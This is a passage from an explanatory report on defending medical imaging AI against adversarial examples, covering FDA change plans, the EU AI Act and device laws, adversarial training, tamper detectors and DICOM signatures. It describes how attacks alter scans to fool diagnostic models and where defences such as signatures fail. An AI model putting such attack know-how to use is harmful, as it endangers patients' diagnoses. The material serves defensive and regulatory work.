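A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer make changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The FDA must first authorise the plan as part of an application for the device itself. The decision summary for Paige Prostate describes a locked product and mentions no such plan, so Paige would need at least one new 510(k) to add a filter. It could use that application to seek both clearance for the filter and authorisation of a PCCP for later updates. Updates will probably be needed because attackers can adapt to a filter.

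The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives some reason to think a filter could qualify, because its examples of suitable changes include limited transformations of the input data, such as normalisation. The 2025 reissue keeps the three-part structure for a plan: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

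The FDA wants the description to contain a few specific changes that the maker can test. Paige could name one type of filter, the range of strengths it might use and the point in the processing where it would act. "Add defences against new attacks as necessary" would be too vague. Paige would also have to say how often it expects to make updates and whether every hospital would get the same settings.

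In the protocol, Paige would have to explain where the test slides come from, whether it will retrain the model on filtered images, and how it will tell users about an update. It would also have to set the pass marks in advance. For this filter, they could include a fall in sensitivity of less than 2 percentage points, a similar limit for specificity, separate results for small tumours and a minimum accuracy under a specified adaptive attack. If an update failed and Paige couldn't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it would have to record the failure and not release the update.

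The FDA asks makers to compare each new version with both the original product and the latest version. Paige needs the comparison with the original because small losses can add up. If it compared each update only with the previous version, three updates could each pass while lowering sensitivity by 1.9 points, a total loss of 5.7 points. Paige would also need new test slides from time to time to avoid tuning the product to the old ones.

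In the impact assessment, Paige would weigh the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together. The combined assessment matters if Paige plans to both adjust the filter and retrain the model, because a filter that is harmless with the old model may not be harmless with the new one.

The FDA says that departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and selling such a device is illegal. If Paige wanted to counter a new attack with a filter outside the plan, and the change was significant, it would first need a new submission, which would delay its response. A plan is therefore most useful against attacks that the maker can anticipate.

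However, asking for a plan carries little regulatory risk. If the FDA and the maker can't resolve problems with the plan, the maker can withdraw it and the agency may still authorise the device. Paige could then sell the first filtered version, but would have to return to the FDA for later changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

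## What European law requires, with China for comparison

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, mentions adversarial examples by name, whereas the FDA deals with them only in guidance. The Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI, which includes most diagnostic software, to take measures against such attacks where appropriate. In July 2026, the EU postponed this duty for medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028, and a proposal now before the European Parliament would stop it from applying to them directly. For now, a maker that adds a filter has to satisfy only the EU's device laws, which deal with cybersecurity in general terms.

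### What Article 15 says

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The maker must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the full text.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that researchers use "robustness" both for resistance to attacks and for coping with ordinary changes such as a new X-ray machine. Article 15 of the Act puts errors and faults under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity, so good results across many scanners would count mainly towards the robustness requirement.

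The cybersecurity paragraph requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance. The maker's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. "Where appropriate", they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks specific to AI. The listed attacks include adversarial examples, poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. The last matters to any company that builds on a downloaded pathology foundation model.

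A filter is a measure to prevent an attack, software that flags altered images is one to detect it, and sending a flagged scan to a radiologist would be a response. Article 15 doesn't require these specific measures, so a maker could choose adversarial training or digital signatures instead.

The words "where appropriate" qualify the list of measures but not the general rule that the system must be resilient. A maker could reasonably argue that a filter is inappropriate for mammograms because it erases small calcifications. The maker would have more trouble arguing that no measure is appropriate, especially if researchers have already published attacks on the model it uses. This reading is untested because the duty does not yet apply to anyone.

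The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an intruder better than an insider such as Finlayson and colleagues' dishonest doctor, who has permission to submit images. However, Article 15 defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model err, whoever sends them, so a maker would be unwise to ignore insiders.

Article 15 also gives no guidance on trading one quality against another. Suppose a filter lowers a product's sensitivity on ordinary images from 90% to 89% but raises it from 10% to 60% under a particular attack. The product is now less accurate but more secure, and both levels must be "appropriate". Article 9 of the Act helps a little, because it requires makers to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, but makers choose those thresholds themselves.

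### The missing standards

EU legislators usually leave details such as the choice of attack, perturbation budget and pass mark to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Without one, the manufacturer has to justify its own choices.

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one standard on accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) and another on cybersecurity (prEN 18282), but the work is late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, gives the delay in standards as one of the main reasons. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, many of the standards and guidelines that makers need were still in development after the regulation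 took effect in July 2026.

Splitting the subject between two standards could let a manufacturer pass the accuracy test with a weak filter and the security test with a strong one, unless the assessor checks that both tests use the same filter settings.

The standards also have to work for recruitment software and credit scoring as well as tumour detection, so they are unlikely to set a perturbation budget for mammograms and will more probably describe how to choose and run a test. A new provision in the 2026 regulation could lead to more specific help, because it requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act together with laws on particular products. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement.

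Under the 2026 regulation, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Medical device makers cannot use this route because that law excludes medical devices, as the Medical Device Coordination Group notes in MDCG (2025), a set of frequently asked questions on how the AI Act and the device laws interact.

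### The device laws that already apply

Software that analyses CT scans or mammograms falls under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Software that analyses tissue slides falls under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), because the tissue is a sample taken from the body. Both laws require makers to develop software according to the state of the art, manage its risks, including those to information security, and verify and validate it. Makers must also specify the security measures the software needs, such as protection against unauthorised access.

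According to the MDCG, neither law explicitly covers AI-specific risks. Their reference to the state of the art could still cover adversarial examples, because researchers have published so many attacks.

The coordination group, made up of representatives of the EU's member states, has also issued general guidance on device cybersecurity, MDCG 2019-16. The 2025 document cites it when explaining that makers need to consider how security and safety risks affect each other. A filter's effects on attacks and on signs of disease therefore belong in the same risk assessment, and the remaining risk has to be acceptable given the benefit.

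Neither document is binding. The 2025 one is a poor checklist for adversarial robustness because its answer on cybersecurity mentions data and model poisoning but not adversarial examples.

Under the device laws, makers should first make the design as safe as possible, then add protective measures such as alarms, and finally give users safety information. Because of this order of priority, a warning in the manual that attackers may alter images is not enough if the maker could reasonably have built a safer product. A radiologist's independent reading can count towards controlling the risk, because the coordination group accepts human oversight as a risk management measure. But the order of priority doesn't automatically favour a filter that hides disease in many patients' images to protect a few patients, since that is hardly a safer design.

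The maker must also have clinical evidence for the filtered product. For pathology software, the IVDR divides this evidence into scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance, much like IMDRF's three parts. A filter on prostate biopsy images would not affect scientific validity, because the link between malignant cells and cancer stays the same. It could affect analytical performance by making the software miss those cells, and clinical performance if pathologists then missed them too.

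The AI Act uses "validation data" as engineers do, to mean data for tuning a model, and calls the data for the independent evaluation before sale "testing data". A manufacturer has to draw up a single technical file for the AI Act and the device laws, so the file should explain which meaning of "validation" applies to each set of images.

### Who checks

A notified body must assess most diagnostic AI before its maker can sell it in the EU. Notified bodies are organisations that EU states designate for this work, and many are private companies. Under the AI Act, a medical AI product is high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) or the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which generally means class IIa or above under the MDR and class B or above under the IVDR.

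Software that a hospital develops and uses only in-house does not need a notified body if it meets certain conditions, so it isn't high-risk under the Act. A hospital could therefore build its own tumour detector without having to meet Article 15, which would apply to an identical product sold by a company. The coordination group and the AI Board, which represents member states on AI policy, plan further guidance on such software.

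The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of its usual assessment of a medical device, not in a second assessment. Under the 2026 regulation, existing notified bodies may do this if the authorities have checked their competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Their designation will state which types of AI they can assess, and one of the categories is AI that processes images and video. A notified body with medical imaging experts could still know little about adaptive attacks.

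For classes IIa and IIb under the MDR, and B and C under the IVDR, notified bodies review the technical documentation of only a sample of devices. Software that detects cancer on slides is normally in class C, where the notified body must review at least one representative device from each group of similar ones before certification. If a company sells similar products for prostate, breast and colon biopsies, the notified body might examine the attack tests for only one of them.

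Software that approves payments may get even less outside scrutiny. If a public health insurer used AI to decide whether patients were eligible for treatment, the software could be high-risk under Annex III, a separate list in the Act, without being a medical device. Its maker would then check compliance itself, without a notified body. Yet Finlayson and colleagues expect fraud in this kind of use.

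### The timetable and older products

The 2026 regulation replaced several of the AI Act's original dates. These are the ones that matter most for diagnostic AI.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which overlapping duties it will limit |
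| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Products already on sale before 2 August 2028 do not have to comply at once. Under the 2026 regulation, this exemption applies to a product's type and model. If the maker lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. In 2025 the coordination group had interpreted the exemption more strictly, treating each unit as a separate product.

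This gives makers a reason not to improve the security of older products. Suppose a company first sells a mammography product in 2026 and wants to add a filter in 2029. If the filter counts as a significant design change, the company must comply with all the high-risk duties, including those on training data, record-keeping and human oversight, whereas it could keep selling the vulnerable version as before. Adding the filter before August 2028 would not trigger these duties under the AI Act, though the company would still have to follow the device laws.

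Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. If public hospitals count as public authorities, many older products intended for them could lose their exemption from Article 15 on that date.

### When a filter needs a new assessment

If a notified body has individually assessed a device, the MDR and IVDR generally require the maker to get its approval for any change that could affect safety or performance. This test is close to the American one for a new 510(k), and a filter that changes the model's input for every patient would probably meet it. The notified body might accept a comparison on stored images if the filter changed very few results. For products the notified body has assessed only by sampling, the maker must still tell it about plans for substantial changes.

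Adding a filter could also force makers of some pathology products to obtain full IVDR certification earlier than planned. Trevino writes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that a large share of in vitro diagnostics on the EU market still rely on certificates or declarations under the older directive. The transitional periods that allow this end in 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on the risk class. A product loses this status earlier if its maker significantly changes its design or intended purpose.

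From August 2028, the AI Act will also require a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition does not require the effect to be harmful, so a filter added to improve resilience could count even if it worked perfectly, because it is meant to affect compliance with Article 15. The Commission has yet to explain the term in guidelines, and the coordination group says that how they apply to medical devices will then need to be worked out.

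A maker can avoid a new assessment by describing future changes in the original one. According to the coordination group, such changes do not count as substantial modifications under the AI Act, or as changes to the certified device under the MDR and IVDR. This approach resembles the American change control plan. But the group's answer concerns systems that continue to learn after sale, and most diagnostic products are frozen. The Act's definition seems to exempt any change that the maker planned and the assessor checked, so a frozen product with a range of pre-tested filter strengths should qualify too. A maker would be wise to confirm this with its notified body before relying on it. The group expects future EU guidance on such plans to build on work by IMDRF.

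### Should medical devices leave the AI Act?

Device makers have argued throughout that they should not have to follow two sets of rules. MedTech Europe (2026), their trade association, wants the EU to put its requirements for medical AI into the MDR and IVDR, and says this would avoid overlapping obligations while keeping standards high. The European Parliament supported this in March 2026, but the Council, which represents the member states, wanted both sets of rules to apply. MedTech Europe reports that the Council's position prevailed in the negotiations.

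As a compromise, the 2026 regulation lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where a product law already gives equal or better protection, provided that overall protection doesn't fall. Such limits should be easiest for paperwork and quality management, where the laws have similar requirements. They would be difficult to justify for adversarial examples, because the MDR and IVDR have no equivalent provision. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that makers must follow both regimes until the Commission adopts such limits.

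The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as COM(2025) 1023, would move the MDR and IVDR to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in that section, and Article 15 is not among them. The Commission would instead add AI requirements for medical devices to the device rules through later legal acts.

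The Parliament's public health committee backed its version of the reform on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to the Romanian news site Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the MDR, and asks the Commission to propose rules designed for medical AI. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which it can start negotiating with the Council. The outcome is still uncertain despite the committee's large majority, because the Council insisted on parallel rules a few months ago.

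Critics fear that safeguards will disappear. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a September press release, the German TÜV association warns against a "Sektor-Exit", in which medical devices leave the AI Act under cover of the device reform. It asks how the EU can call for AI tests while deleting AI rules. *AI Act Updates Risk ‘Consumer Harm’ From Medical Devices* (Underwood, 2026) reports a similar warning from civil society organisations in April, when the Parliament and Council were still negotiating the earlier changes. Both sides have a financial interest, since manufacturers save money if there are fewer requirements, while some TÜV companies are notified bodies and earn money from assessments.

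Until replacement rules exist, the critics have the better argument on adversarial examples. Article 15 is the only provision in these laws that mentions the attack, so removing it would create a gap, not just end a duplication. The gap could be temporary. When the EU moved machinery to Section B in July 2026, it required the Commission to write the AI Act's main requirements, including Article 15's, into the machinery rules by August 2028 and to keep protection at a consistent level. If it did the same for medical devices, patients would lose little protection, and makers might gain rules that suit medical images better than Article 15 does.

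Even supporters of the move see a risk in its timing. Trevino reports that MedTech Europe finds the drafting not clear enough and warns that the boundary between the laws will remain open to interpretation until the new acts exist. Gilbert, an observer quoted by Medical Device Network, welcomes the change but expects a "disorderly transition" first.

Other parts of the reform could matter more to a maker with a filter. Both the Commission and the parliamentary committee want fewer product updates to require a full reassessment, and MedTech Europe wants a clearer line between changes makers can make on their own and those they can't. If a filter counted as a change makers could make on their own, they could respond to new attacks faster, but no outsider would check beforehand whether it hid disease. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the proposal would also let makers use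 more non-clinical evidence, including computer-based studies. That would suit a comparison of filtered and unfiltered images.

The same article says that some software would move to a lower risk class. A product that no longer needed a notified body would also stop being high-risk under the AI Act. Article 15 might then no longer apply to it, even if the Parliament and Council kept medical devices under the Act.

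### China's approach

The Center for Medical Device Evaluation, part of China's device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, published a guideline in March 2022 on registering AI medical devices. Where relevant to the product, the guideline appears to call for stress tests, which use rare or unusual real cases such as an uncommon tumour, and adversarial tests, which use deliberately altered data. It does not appear to set a perturbation budget or a minimum score. These points are provisional, and a maker preparing an application should check them against the current Chinese text.

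The results seem to be part of an overall evaluation of the algorithm, alongside its ordinary test scores and clinical evidence. If performance is poor or varies too much, the maker may have to restrict what the product is for or where hospitals can use it. For example, a model that failed an adversarial test might be limited to hospitals where a radiologist reads every scan. This restriction would avoid the main drawback of a filter, which is that it alters the images.

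If this reading is right, China starts from a test, while the EU starts from a duty to be resilient. A test report gives the reviewer something definite to examine, but the Chinese guideline, like the FDA's draft, lets the maker choose the strength of the attack. Article 15 also leaves that choice to the maker until the European standards are ready, and it doesn't say that makers must attack their own models.

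## Protecting the model without altering the image

Neither the FDA nor the EU requires a manufacturer to defend its model by filtering images. The manufacturer can instead train the model to resist attacks, or check each image for tampering before the model analyzes it. Clinicians who read the scan themselves also provide some protection. These measures leave the image unchanged, so they can't erase a calcification, but retraining the model can still change its results for patients whose images haven't been tampered with.

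### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training uses attacked images as teaching material. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, write its aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The part after "max" is the attacker's task, as in the earlier formula. The part after "min" is the defender's task, which is to choose model weights $\theta$ that keep the average loss low even on those worst images. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each small batch of images, the computer attacks the current model with projected gradient descent, then adjusts the weights to do better on the attacked images. With seven attack steps per batch, each adjustment takes about eight gradient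 calculations instead of one.

Adversarial training has to recalculate the attack as the model changes. Wang and colleagues suggest that their noise pattern for pathology models could be used in this training. Training on that fixed pattern alone would probably not be enough, because a model could learn to ignore it and remain vulnerable to others.

The toy model from the beginning added up 10,000 pixels with tiny weights, so an attack that changed each pixel by one brightness level moved its score by 100. Suppose a retrained model uses only the 100 pixels of a mass that is 50 levels brighter than the surrounding tissue, with a weight of 0.01 for each pixel. The mass adds 50 to the score, and a one-level attack can subtract only 1.

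But the retrained model has to ignore faint signs of disease. If a disease appears as a haze three levels brighter than healthy lung, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to four levels can add or remove the haze. A model that gives the right answer under this attack can't be relying on the haze, even in images that nobody has attacked. In principle, adversarial training should be safer than filtering for small, bright signs, such as the calcification that a median filter erased, which was 80 levels brighter than its surroundings.

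Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested whether the patterns that attacks exploit contain real information about disease. They altered each training image so that a model mistook it for a randomly chosen class, and relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged but mislabelled. A new model trained only on these images scored 81.62% on ordinary pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%, and 59.24% on a nine-class pathology task, where guessing gives 11%. Only the adversarial noise linked the images to their labels, so models learn something useful from patterns that people can't see. Adversarial training discourages models from using these patterns, which helps explain why it lowers accuracy on clean images.

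### Results on medical images

Mouton and colleagues trained models for five medical tasks and attacked them with changes of up to four brightness levels. Ordinary models scored almost zero under attack, while adversarially trained ones scored between 57% and 74%. On clean images, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08% in pathology and from 82.90% to 72.60% on retinal scans.

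The adversarially trained models also did better on four of the five tasks when the researchers, rather than attacking the images, blurred them, compressed them or altered their contrast. Average accuracy on the altered retinal scans rose from 27.72% to 60.90%. A maker whose product struggles with new scanners might therefore have a reason to use adversarial training even if attacks are rare. However, the images were only 32 pixels wide, and the changes were artificial.

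Hao, Arefan and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, tested several kinds of training on mammograms at the University of Pittsburgh. They used 4,346 images from one institution and 5,202 from a public Chinese collection. Their own method, ARFL, trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rewards the model for using features that correlate strongly with the diagnosis. The table shows AUROC scores.

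| Training | First set, clean | First set, attacked | Chinese set, clean | Chinese set, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.692 | 0.588 | 0.649 | 0.415 |
| Attacked images only | 0.617 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.437 |
| Half clean, half attacked | 0.657 | 0.596 | 0.678 | 0.663 |
| Half and half, with ARFL | 0.693 | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.673 |

Training only on attacked images made the model worse than guessing on clean Chinese mammograms. Hao and colleagues think their datasets may have been too small for that method. ARFL avoided the loss on clean images, but the test was easy because the attack changed each pixel by at most 0.0001, about a fortieth of a brightness level if the scale runs from 0 to 1. The ordinary model was also weak, scoring 0.692 on the first set, whereas Zhou and colleagues' mammogram model scored 0.82.

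The Pittsburgh team also tried training on fake images from a generative network. Carey reports in *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks* that routine adversarial training then gave an AUROC of 0.999 on fakes but 0.412 on real mammograms. A company that reported only the first figure would seem to have solved the problem. The researchers blame "label leakage". The generator probably leaves different traces in its two kinds of fake, so the model can identify the expected answer without looking for cancer. A revised method scored 0.637 on fakes and 0.630 on real images.

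The choice of network can matter as much as the training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) trained five networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, then attacked the networks with changes of up to four levels. The table shows each network's accuracy.

| Network | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
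|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 87.73% | 12.73% | 82.27% | 73.79% |
| DenseNet121 | 89.55% | 0.30% | 70.15% | 46.97% |
| ResNet50 | 88.94% | 0.00% | 60.15% | 27.88% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.03% | 0.00% | 46.52% | 7.42% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.15% | 0.00% | 70.15% | 0.15% |

The two networks at the bottom are designed to run on modest hardware, and adversarial training hardly protected them. Some of these results look wrong. The adversarially trained ResNet50 scored 60.15% on clean images but 82.73% when attacked with the one-step fast gradient sign method. An attack should not make a model more accurate, so this suggests a fault in the training or the test. ConvNeXt's scores do not have this problem, so they are more believable, although the researchers trained each network only once.

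Results also differ between types of image. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on clean chest X-rays but did reduce it somewhat on ultrasound. On mammograms, it raised accuracy under most attacks by no more than five points. Gains were larger in an earlier experiment on cancer images, first posted in 2021, where adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by up to 42.9 points on CT, 35.7 on mammograms and 73.2 on MRI, though it helped less as the attacker's changes grew. Training with image changes that were too small gave little protection, while changes that were too large stopped the model from learning properly.

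Knowing about adversarial training helps an attacker less than knowing about a filter, because researchers normally test adversarially trained models with full access to the weights. The protection still depends on the attack used in training. Levy and colleagues reduced the lung CT ensemble to 0% accuracy even though its training set included attacked images. Training against changes of four levels is also unlikely to protect much against the 20-level changes in Wang and colleagues' noise pattern.

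### A retrained model needs new evidence

Adversarial training replaces the model that the maker validated. Any weight can change, so any patient's result can change, and the old sensitivity and specificity figures no longer apply to the product. The maker has to run the retrained model on clean test images, compare its results with the original model's case by case, and identify which cancers it now misses. If the changes are large enough to affect clinicians' performance, the maker may also need a new reader study.

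Many of the losses reported above are too large for a product already in use. ConvNeXt lost 5.5 points of accuracy on clean images, more than a 2-point limit like the one suggested for Paige Prostate would allow. Retraining a foundation model would be a bigger task, because the new features would affect every product built on it.

Adversarial training is best done before the clinical study, because the maker then validates the finished model once. The training adds computing time but no extra study. The same is true of a filter added before the study.

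### Detectors and false alarms

A detector estimates whether someone has altered an image. If the detector flags the image, the software withholds its answer and refers the image to a person. The diagnostic model and its answers for images that pass stay the same.

In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) trained five detectors on clean and attacked images. When the attack changed pixels by about one brightness level, the best detector distinguished the two with 100% accuracy on CT and mammograms and 90.0% on MRI. The weakest was 67.1% accurate on mammograms. All five were less accurate on smaller changes, though these also fooled the diagnostic model less often.

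The researchers then compared the best detector with adversarial training, using test sets that were half clean and half attacked. The table shows diagnostic accuracy.

| Protection | CT | Mammograms | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.58% | 50.18% | 50.00% |
| Detector | 75.63% | 76.43% | 74.07% |
| Adversarial training | 75.76% | 66.61% | 87.88% |
| Both | 77.59% | 70.36% | 79.99% |

The comparison favours the detector, because its score leaves out the attacked images it caught, while the adversarially trained model was scored on all of them. A test set in which half the images are attacked also hides the main practical problem with detectors, which is false alarms.

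Suppose a detector catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of clean images, and one image in 100,000 is attacked. Among 100,000 images, it flags the attacked one and about 1,000 clean ones, so about 0.1% of its alarms are genuine. If a radiologist took five minutes to review each flagged image, finding one attack would take about 83 hours.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's detector, which caught 94.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean images, would raise about 3,200 false alarms for each attack it caught. It raises an alarm if slight random noise changes the model's prediction by more than two standard deviations of the changes seen in clean images. If those changes were normally distributed, the maker would have to raise the threshold to about 4.4 standard deviations to get one false alarm per attack, and the detector would then miss more attacks. The maker would also have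 to test about 300,000 clean images without a single false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the false alarm rate was low enough.

Even Joel and colleagues' perfect score on CT doesn't rule out a false alarm rate as high as 0.35%, or about 350 false alarms for each attack, because their test set had only about 870 clean images.

False alarms become more likely if the detector checks a scan in pieces. If each slice independently had a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, a CT scan with 300 slices would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. The maker should therefore measure false alarms per patient.

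Some false alarms may still be useful. The 2021 experiment also removed the 20% of test images whose diagnosis was easiest to change with a small attack. The model's accuracy on the remaining images was 5.9 points higher on CT, 3.7 on mammograms and 5.2 on MRI. The model often gets easily attacked images wrong even without an attack, so a detector that flagged them would send many difficult cases to a person.

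The consequences of an alarm also depend on who reads the images. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, the software can simply withhold its answer, and the patient loses only a second opinion. If the software normally works alone, each alarm adds a scan for a radiologist to read. Alarms in an insurer's software could be far more likely to be correct. If 2% of submitted images were attacked, and a detector caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct.

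Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that attackers can't adapt to their detector because random noise is hard to design around. They did not test this, and adaptive attackers have defeated other medical detectors. They concede that the detector would be weaker against large patches added to an image, but a radiologist would easily see those.

Another approach is to compare several models and refer the cases on which they disagree. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, propose this mainly to detect poisoned training data. For example, a hospital could compare the current version of its software with older versions and with other vendors' products. The proposal is untested, and Abtahi and colleagues have not assessed its cost. Comparing models would be less reliable against adversarial examples,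 because one attack can fool several models in the same way.

### Signing an image at the scanner

A digital signature shows whether someone has changed a file, regardless of what the image looks like. Levy and colleagues recommend signatures for medical scans, and the DICOM standard already supports them.

1. The scanner creates the image and calculates a hash, a short code derived from the pixel data. Changing a single pixel by one brightness level produces a completely different hash.
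2. The scanner encrypts the hash with a private key that no other device has. The result is the signature, which the scanner stores in the DICOM file.
3. The file travels through the hospital network to PACS and the AI server.
4. Before resizing or normalising the image, the AI server calculates the hash again. It also decrypts the signature with the scanner's public key, which anyone may know.
5. If the two hashes match, the model reads the image. If they differ, the software withholds its answer and alerts the staff.

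DICOM (2024) calls this the creator's signature and describes it as a lifetime check that the pixels are unaltered. DICOM (2026) also defines an authorisation signature, which a technician or physician adds when approving an image. It shows that the pixels match those that person saw. The signer might prove their identity with a login or a smart card.

Knowing how a signature check works doesn't help an attacker much. The attacker can't use gradients to find a valid signature, so they have to steal a key or alter the image at a point the check doesn't cover. An unchanged file passes every time, so there is no trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. A signature check would have exposed the scans that Mirsky and colleagues intercepted on a hospital network, if the scanner had signed them and the receiving software had checked the signatures.

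The main advantage for a device maker is that the model and its input stay the same, so the existing clinical evidence still applies to every image that passes the signature check. The check is also closer than a filter to what the FDA considers a pure security update. The maker would still have to show that the check works and decide what happens to patients whose images fail it.

### Where signatures fail

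Older scanners may not be able to sign images. A hospital can sign its archived scans now, but that only protects them from later changes and can't confirm that they were unaltered before. If the AI software rejects unsigned images, patients with scans from older equipment get no result, but if it accepts them, an attacker can get an altered image through by deleting its signature.

Legitimate edits can also invalidate a signature. Hospitals often remove patients' names before sending scans to researchers or an outside company. The supplement that introduced signatures to DICOM lets the signer choose which parts of the file to cover, so a signature on the pixels alone would remain valid after a name was removed. But an attacker could then attach one patient's genuine, signed scan to another patient's record. The authorisation signature must cover any information displayed to the signer, so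 if the signer saw the patient's name, deleting it invalidates the signature.

Software that makes a legitimate change to a signed image can sign the new version. The AI server then has to trust that software as well as the scanner. A hospital that applies lossy compression after signing would need a second signature, because the compression changes the pixels.

The 2026 edition of the DICOM standard also still permits MD5 and SHA-1, two old methods of calculating a hash. Researchers have long been able to create two different files with the same hash under either method. This doesn't let an attacker easily make a file that matches the hash of an image a scanner has already signed, but a hospital setting up signatures now should choose a newer method from the standard's list.

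A valid signature proves only that the image has not changed since signing. If malware inside the scanner alters the image before signing, the scanner signs the altered version. The dishonest dermatologist in Finlayson and colleagues' example could edit a photograph and then sign it. A camera that signed each picture automatically would make this harder, but the dermatologist could still photograph an edited picture on a screen.

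The same limit applies to the physical specimen. If someone put a patterned coverslip on a tissue slide, as Wang and colleagues imagine, the scanner would record the pattern and sign the image. The signature would also be valid if a laboratory had swapped two patients' slides. A valid signature also doesn't protect against an attack made inside the AI server after the signature is checked.

### How widely hospitals use signatures

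The available evidence suggests that few hospitals sign their scans or check the signatures, though no published survey appears to show how many do. The DICOM standard makes the creator's signature optional, and Levy and colleagues say only that some scanners support it. An expert quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* says hospitals can't use most of DICOM's security features because manufacturers haven't implemented them. The article is undated, so the situation may have improved.

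At least one site has used digital signatures routinely. *Realizing Digital Signatures for Medical Imaging and Reporting in a PACS Environment* (Lien, Yang and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in Taiwan based on health professionals' smart cards. Technicians signed images from six types of equipment when checking their quality, and radiologists signed their reports. The system had been in daily use for more than two years, and the technicians' signatures did not slow the department down. This suggests that the obstacle is getting manufacturers and hospitals to adopt signatures, not the extra work for staff. But this is only one site, and national smart cards may have made its task easier than it would be for most hospitals.

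Many hospitals have had more basic security problems. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, cite studies from 2015 to 2020 that each found hundreds of PACS archives exposed to the internet, with the numbers rising over time. Eichelberg and colleagues recommend firewalls, separate network segments for medical devices, and giving each user only the access they need. These measures make images harder to reach and also protect patient records, but they do little against an employee who is allowed to open the scan.

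### The clinician as a safeguard

A radiologist can correct some of the software's mistakes. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports that AI wrongly flagged lung nodules on chest X-rays at rates of 5.8% to 27.6%. When radiologists checked the results, the rates fell to between 2.4% and 12.6%. If the ends of those ranges correspond, the radiologists removed somewhat more than half of the false findings. These were ordinary errors, so the figures don't show how well radiologists would correct errors caused by an attack.

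A radiologist's own reading protects better against adversarial noise than against convincing false tumours. Zhou and colleagues add that people can often spot crude patches pasted onto an image.

An attack can do less harm if the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the software's result. Suppose an attacker makes the software miss ten cancers, nine of which a radiologist working alone would find. If the radiologist decides before seeing the software's result and doesn't change the decision, they miss one cancer, the same as without software. If false "no cancer" results persuade the radiologist to drop three of the nine findings, they miss four. If the hospital lets the software clear scans it judges normal without a radiologist reading them, all ten cancers are missed.

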